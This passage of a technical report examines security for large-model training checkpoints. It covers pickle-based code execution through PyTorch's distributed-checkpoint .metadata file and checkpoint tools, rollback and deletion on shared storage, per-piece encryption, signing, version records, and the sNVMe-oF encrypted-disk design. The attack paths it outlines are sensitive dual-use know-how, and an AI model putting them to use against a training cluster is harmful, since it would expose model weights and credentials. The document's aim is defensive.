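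An altered checkpoint does nothing until someone loads it. A healthy run continues from memory and saves new checkpoints, as Lablup's cluster did about every 2.2 hours. The attacker therefore has to alter the newest checkpoint shortly before a failure, or cause the failure, for example by cutting the node's storage connection. The final checkpoint of a run is an easier target, because people will load it to evaluate or deploy the model.

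### Code that runs when a checkpoint loads

Python programs often save objects in a format called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects. Those instructions can call any Python function, so loading an attacker's pickle file can run the attacker's code.

PyTorch restricted this in version 2.6 by turning on a setting called weights_only by default. According to PyTorch's *torch.load* documentation, the setting limits the loading function to tensors, simple values, dictionaries and types that the user has explicitly allowed. The documentation still warns users never to load data from an untrusted source.

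Some users have to relax the setting, and each exception widens what a checkpoint may contain. *BC-Breaking Change*, which announced the new default, tells people who load whole saved models to turn it off, but advises against saving models that way. NVIDIA's *dist_checkpointing package*, which documents checkpoints for the Megatron Core training library, shows how to allow a missing class.

The restriction has also had bugs. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), attackers could run code despite the setting in version 2.5.1 and earlier. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes a later flaw, fixed in version 2.10.0, that let a malicious file corrupt memory and potentially run code.

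The distributed format gets only part of the benefit of the new default:

| Part of the checkpoint | How PyTorch loads it | Can it run code? |
|---|---|---|
| Single file | Restricted by default since 2.6 | Not by design, if the default is on |
| Distributed format: tensors | Restricted | Not by design |
| Distributed format: other objects | Unrestricted in a 2025 copy of the code | Yes |
| Distributed format: .metadata | Ordinary pickle in 2.7 | Yes |

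In the case in the third row, PyTorch's default planner, the component that puts loaded items in place, explicitly turns off torch.load's default safety restriction. This is easy to miss because PyTorch's documentation says only that the distributed loader uses torch.load for non-tensor data, which might suggest that the restriction applies.

The .metadata file matters more, because every rank reads it. By altering this one small file, an attacker could run code on every GPU node in the job, with the job's rights, without replacing terabytes of weights. The attacker would then have the decrypted weights, the job's storage credentials and perhaps access to other checkpoints.

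An anonymous report, *PyTorch DCP Metadata Pickle Deserialization RCE*, claims that both unrestricted loads remain in version 2.12.0 and describes a test in which a harmless command ran. Nobody appears to have reviewed the report, but the code it quotes closely matches the 2.7 source. Megatron Core may also be affected, since NVIDIA's *core.dist_checkpointing.strategies.cached_metadata_filesystem_reader* describes a reader that extends PyTorch's. An operator should check how the installed versions load .metadata rather than infer it from the torch.load default.

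Tools that convert or inspect checkpoints can have the same problem:

- Zero Day Initiative's *CVE-2025-23298* demonstrates a malicious checkpoint that runs a command in NVIDIA Merlin, a toolkit for recommendation models, before any weights have loaded.
- HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025) reports unsafe loading in a PyTorch Lightning function that converts checkpoints from DeepSpeed, another training library.
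- Rapid7's *CVE-2026-31214* describes it in a script for shrinking checkpoints.

An engineer might run such a tool on a workstation, which would carry the attack beyond the cluster.

Code execution from a malicious checkpoint is therefore well established, but in these cases the attacker supplied the file directly. The claim that an attacker could deliver such a file by forging an NVMe write or impersonating an NFS user is an inference that combines separate evidence for the delivery and for the code execution.

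### Safer formats and their limits

safetensors is a file format without pickle. According to Unit 42, the threat research group at Palo Alto Networks, it can hold only model weights and one JSON object of metadata. PyTorch's security policy, in the copy that Debian's *SECURITY.md* provides, calls it the safest option but also the most restricted.

A safetensors file can store the tensors in a training checkpoint, including Adam's averages, but the settings and other Python objects have to go elsewhere. PyTorch 2.7 includes an option, off by default, to save the data files as safetensors, but its standard writer saves .metadata as a pickle either way. Anyone who finds safetensors files in a checkpoint directory should therefore check the other files there too.

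A change to ML Flashpoint, a checkpointing project from Google, keeps the .metadata format but loads only classes on an approved list. A comment in the code gives shared storage and other nodes as examples of untrusted sources, so the developers evidently considered this risk.

Huawei advises users of its training hardware to deny unauthorized users write permission on the checkpoint directory and the directories above it. This is sensible, but over AUTH_SYS the server can't tell who is unauthorized. A safe format also doesn't reveal altered weights, because the altered values are still valid data.

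### Older copies, deletion and blocking

A job that restarts from last week's checkpoint loads it without errors, and the loss looks plausible for a model at that stage. Losing a week of training on 16,000 accelerators would waste about 2.7 million accelerator-hours, though someone would probably notice the old step number before a full week was lost.

On a file share, an attacker can replace a checkpoint with an older one just by renaming a directory. On an NVMe disk, they can write back blocks they copied earlier, and a storage administrator could restore an old snapshot. These are inferences from how storage works.

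An attacker needs the same access to delete a checkpoint as to alter it, but less to keep others from reaching it. Taranov and colleagues demonstrated several ways to block access, including forging disconnects and using up a node's queue pairs.

PyTorch's writer adds a small risk when a job saves over an existing checkpoint, which version 2.7 allows by default. It writes the new index under a temporary name, deletes the old index file, .metadata, and then renames the new one to .metadata. If the connection fails between the last two steps, the directory has no .metadata file. Saving each checkpoint in a new directory avoids this and keeps the previous checkpoint as a fallback.

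### Encrypting before the data leaves the node

If a GPU node encrypts its share of the checkpoint before passing it to the storage client, everyone beyond the node sees only ciphertext, including an on-path attacker, an impostor host and the storage administrator. This encryption also works over AUTH_SYS, and over InfiniBand, where IPsec isn't available. The RNIC can still place the data directly, because RDMA moves encrypted bytes like any others.

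Each node can also encrypt its own share of the checkpoint, so the storage servers do no extra work. If 2,000 nodes save equal shares of a 14 TB checkpoint, each encrypts 7 GB. That takes about two seconds at the 3.6 GB/s that *RoCE BALBOA* reported for software encryption on a server processor.

Large checkpoints require some care with encryption. The common choice, AES-GCM, hides the data and produces a tag that reveals alteration. It also needs an initialization vector (IV), a number that must never repeat under the same key, because a repeat can expose the plaintext. Chrapek and colleagues calculate that with random IVs one key is safe for only 64.1 GB, counting one IV for every 16 bytes. With one IV for each 1 MB piece, the same limit would be about 4.2 PB, or 300 full checkpoints, so using a new key for each checkpoint leaves a wide margin.

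Small pieces are also better for loading. PyTorch lets a job restart on a different number of GPUs, with each rank reading only the parts it needs. If one tag covered a whole file, a rank would have to read the whole file to check any of it. With 1 MB pieces, a rank checks only the pieces it reads, and the IVs and tags add about 370 MB to 14 TB of data. Each tag should also cover the piece's position, or an attacker could swap two genuine pieces undetected.

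The checkpoint writer in PyTorch 2.7 has an experimental feature that transforms data files as it saves them, which could be used to encrypt them. The feature doesn't transform .metadata, the index file that also records which transformations to undo. An attacker who can edit .metadata could remove the instruction to decrypt and substitute unencrypted data. Encryption added this way would need a separate check on .metadata, completed before the pickle loader opens the file.

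Encryption also leaves file sizes and save times visible, and it prevents the storage system from compressing the data.

### What a signature proves

A keyed hash reveals changes to a checkpoint, but anyone who can check the hash has the key and can also create a valid hash for an altered checkpoint. With a signature, only holders of the private key can sign, and other machines verify with a public key that needn't be secret. Signatures work well here because many more machines load checkpoints than need to approve them.

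Each rank can hash the pieces it saves. The job then combines the hashes into a list that covers every file, including .metadata, adds the run name and step number, and gets the list signed. With a 32-byte hash for each 1 MB piece, the list for 14 TB is about 430 MB. A tree of hashes could let each rank fetch only the part it needs.

The loader has to check the same bytes it uses. If it verifies a file on the server and then reads the file again, the server or an on-path attacker can return different data the second time. The loader should copy the data into the node's memory, check it there, and only then parse it. This matters most for pickle files, which can run code as soon as parsing begins.

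A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved the checkpoint, but not that the weights are good. If a compromised GPU node saves false values before signing, the signature covers those values. Keeping the private key on a separate signing server prevents the attacker from taking it and lets the server log every request, but the server can't determine from a hash whether the training was honest.

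Signing also doesn't hide anything, so it has to accompany encryption if theft is a concern.

### Version records against rollback

An old checkpoint still has a valid signature, so checking signatures does not detect a rollback. To detect one, the loader must get the identity of the newest checkpoint from a source other than the storage system it is checking.

A small record on another machine can show whether a checkpoint is the latest one. After each save, the job adds the run's name, the step number and the hash of the signed list to the record. Before a restart, the loader compares the checkpoint with the newest entry. The record grows by only a few hundred bytes per save, so it is much easier to protect than the storage. Nobody who administers the storage should be able to rewrite it.

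The job should add the entry only after every rank has finished writing. Otherwise, a failure during the save leaves a record of an incomplete checkpoint, and the loader rejects the good one before it. If the job fails after the write finishes but before it adds the entry, it still loses one save interval of work.

Training teams also go back to old checkpoints on purpose, for example after the loss has risen sharply, so the record has to accept an authorized return to an earlier step. If jobs can authorize a return, an attacker who controls a job can too, so it is better to require a person's approval.

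### Compromised nodes and lost copies

A GPU node needs the unencrypted weights for training, so an attacker with administrator rights on the node can read its share of them from memory. The attacker may also find the key to the whole checkpoint and could then decrypt the copy on the storage system.

A key server can limit the damage by giving each job's keys only to the nodes running that job. Like Kerberos, this helps little when one job fills nearly every node in the cluster. Using a separate key for each part of the checkpoint would help further while the job runs, but restarting on a different number of GPUs may require combining the parts.

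Encrypting checkpoints also adds the risk of losing the keys. If the key server fails and has no backup, the checkpoints can't be decrypted, and a restart can't begin while the server is unreachable.

Neither encryption nor signing prevents an attacker from deleting a checkpoint or overwriting it with random data. The job detects the damage and won't load the checkpoint, but the checkpoint is still lost. Recovery requires a copy that the GPU nodes can't change, such as a read-only snapshot or a second storage system with different credentials. For NVMe, the storage side has to enforce the write protection. Keeping one 14 TB copy a day for 90 days takes about 1.3 PB. If everything newer than the latest copy were lost, the job would have to repeat up to a day of training.

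### How sNVMe-oF protects the disk

sNVMe-oF, by Chrapek and colleagues, applies encryption, integrity and rollback protection to remote disks instead of to individual checkpoints. It doesn't trust administrators, other customers or the storage devices, but it does trust software running in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area that even the machine's administrator can't read. A TEE can also prove to other machines which software it is running. Denial of service is out of scope, as are attacks that break the TEE.

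The software near the host encrypts each disk sector, usually 4 KB, as

C, Hi = E(k, sector number, IV, data)

where E is an encryption method such as AES-GCM, k is a key for that disk, C is the ciphertext and Hi is the tag. Including the sector number means that an attacker can't swap two sectors undetected. SSDs for data centers can store up to 64 bytes of extra information with each sector, and sNVMe-oF keeps the IV and tag there. The drive writes them together with the data, so a crash can't separate them.

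To keep IVs from repeating, a key server leases each host a range of numbers large enough for 1 TB of writes, so the hosts don't need to coordinate with each other. A 14 TB checkpoint would use up 14 of these ranges.

The design avoids IPsec because the data is already encrypted. To stop replays on the network, it adds

Hn = HMAC(kn, IV || j)

where kn is a key shared with the storage server and j is a counter. Command headers remain unprotected, on the grounds that changing them would achieve little beyond denial of service.

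The storage server keeps a tree of hashes over the IVs for data on the disk. If someone restores an old sector, its IV no longer matches the tree. A conventional tree for a 1 PB drive would need 3.9 TB of memory. Chrapek and colleagues reduce that to about 11.5 GB by grouping 340 IVs under each entry and leaving the lowest level on the disk.

The storage server updates the tree in the background, so the tree can briefly lag behind the disk. To survive a crash at that moment, the server needs about 7 KB of non-volatile memory, a proposed hardware addition.

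### The 2% overhead and how it compares with Linux

Chrapek and colleagues built a prototype on SPDK, with a BlueField-3 card doing the encryption for the host. They connected one host directly to one storage server over a 100 Gb/s link and used a single SSD. With integrity and rollback protection on, the losses were:

| Test | Loss |
|---|---|
| Throughput of large reads | 1–2% |
| Throughput of large writes | 3% |
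| Number of small sequential writes per second | 20–60% |
| Number of small random writes per second | About 70% |
| MLPerf training-data reads | 1–2% |

The low figures apply only when enough requests are in progress to hide the added delay. For small reads, integrity protection alone reduced performance by 40–50% at first, and matching the unprotected system took four or five processor cores.

The MLPerf tests simulated 16 H100 GPUs training an image classifier and one H100 training a medical imaging model. Both workloads mostly read large training files and didn't save checkpoints, so the 3% loss for large writes is a better guide to a checkpoint save. The test doesn't show what happens at 400 Gb/s or with thousands of hosts.

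Linux's own tools for this are dm-crypt, which encrypts a disk, and dm-integrity, which adds hashes. Chrapek and colleagues found that these could use up to 60% of the host's processor on sequential reads and reduce throughput by 12%, and that some combinations reduced it by as much as 50%. With sNVMe-oF, the host's processor use was the same as without protection, at about 6% for a test on one core and three percentage points more for each extra core. This saving requires buying a BlueField card, which did the work in place of the host's processor.

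The comparison may not be exact, because Chrapek and colleagues seem to have tested the Linux tools on the host's local SSD, a different model without the extra space in each sector. dm-integrity has to store its hashes separately and can write data twice to survive crashes, which they say can halve write speed. The two Linux tools also don't detect when an attacker restores an old copy of the disk. A research system called dm-x adds a tree of hashes to detect this, but it was designed for local disks.

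Operators can use dm-crypt with an NVMe target today, which would keep a storage administrator or an impostor host from reading the weights. Without dm-integrity, encryption doesn't reliably reveal whether someone has altered the data.

An ordinary GPU cluster wouldn't get all the guarantees of sNVMe-oF, because they depend on running the training job in a TEE. Without one, a host administrator can read the decrypted disk. They can also save an old checkpoint as new data, and the tree will record it as the latest version. A training run would therefore still need its own version record.
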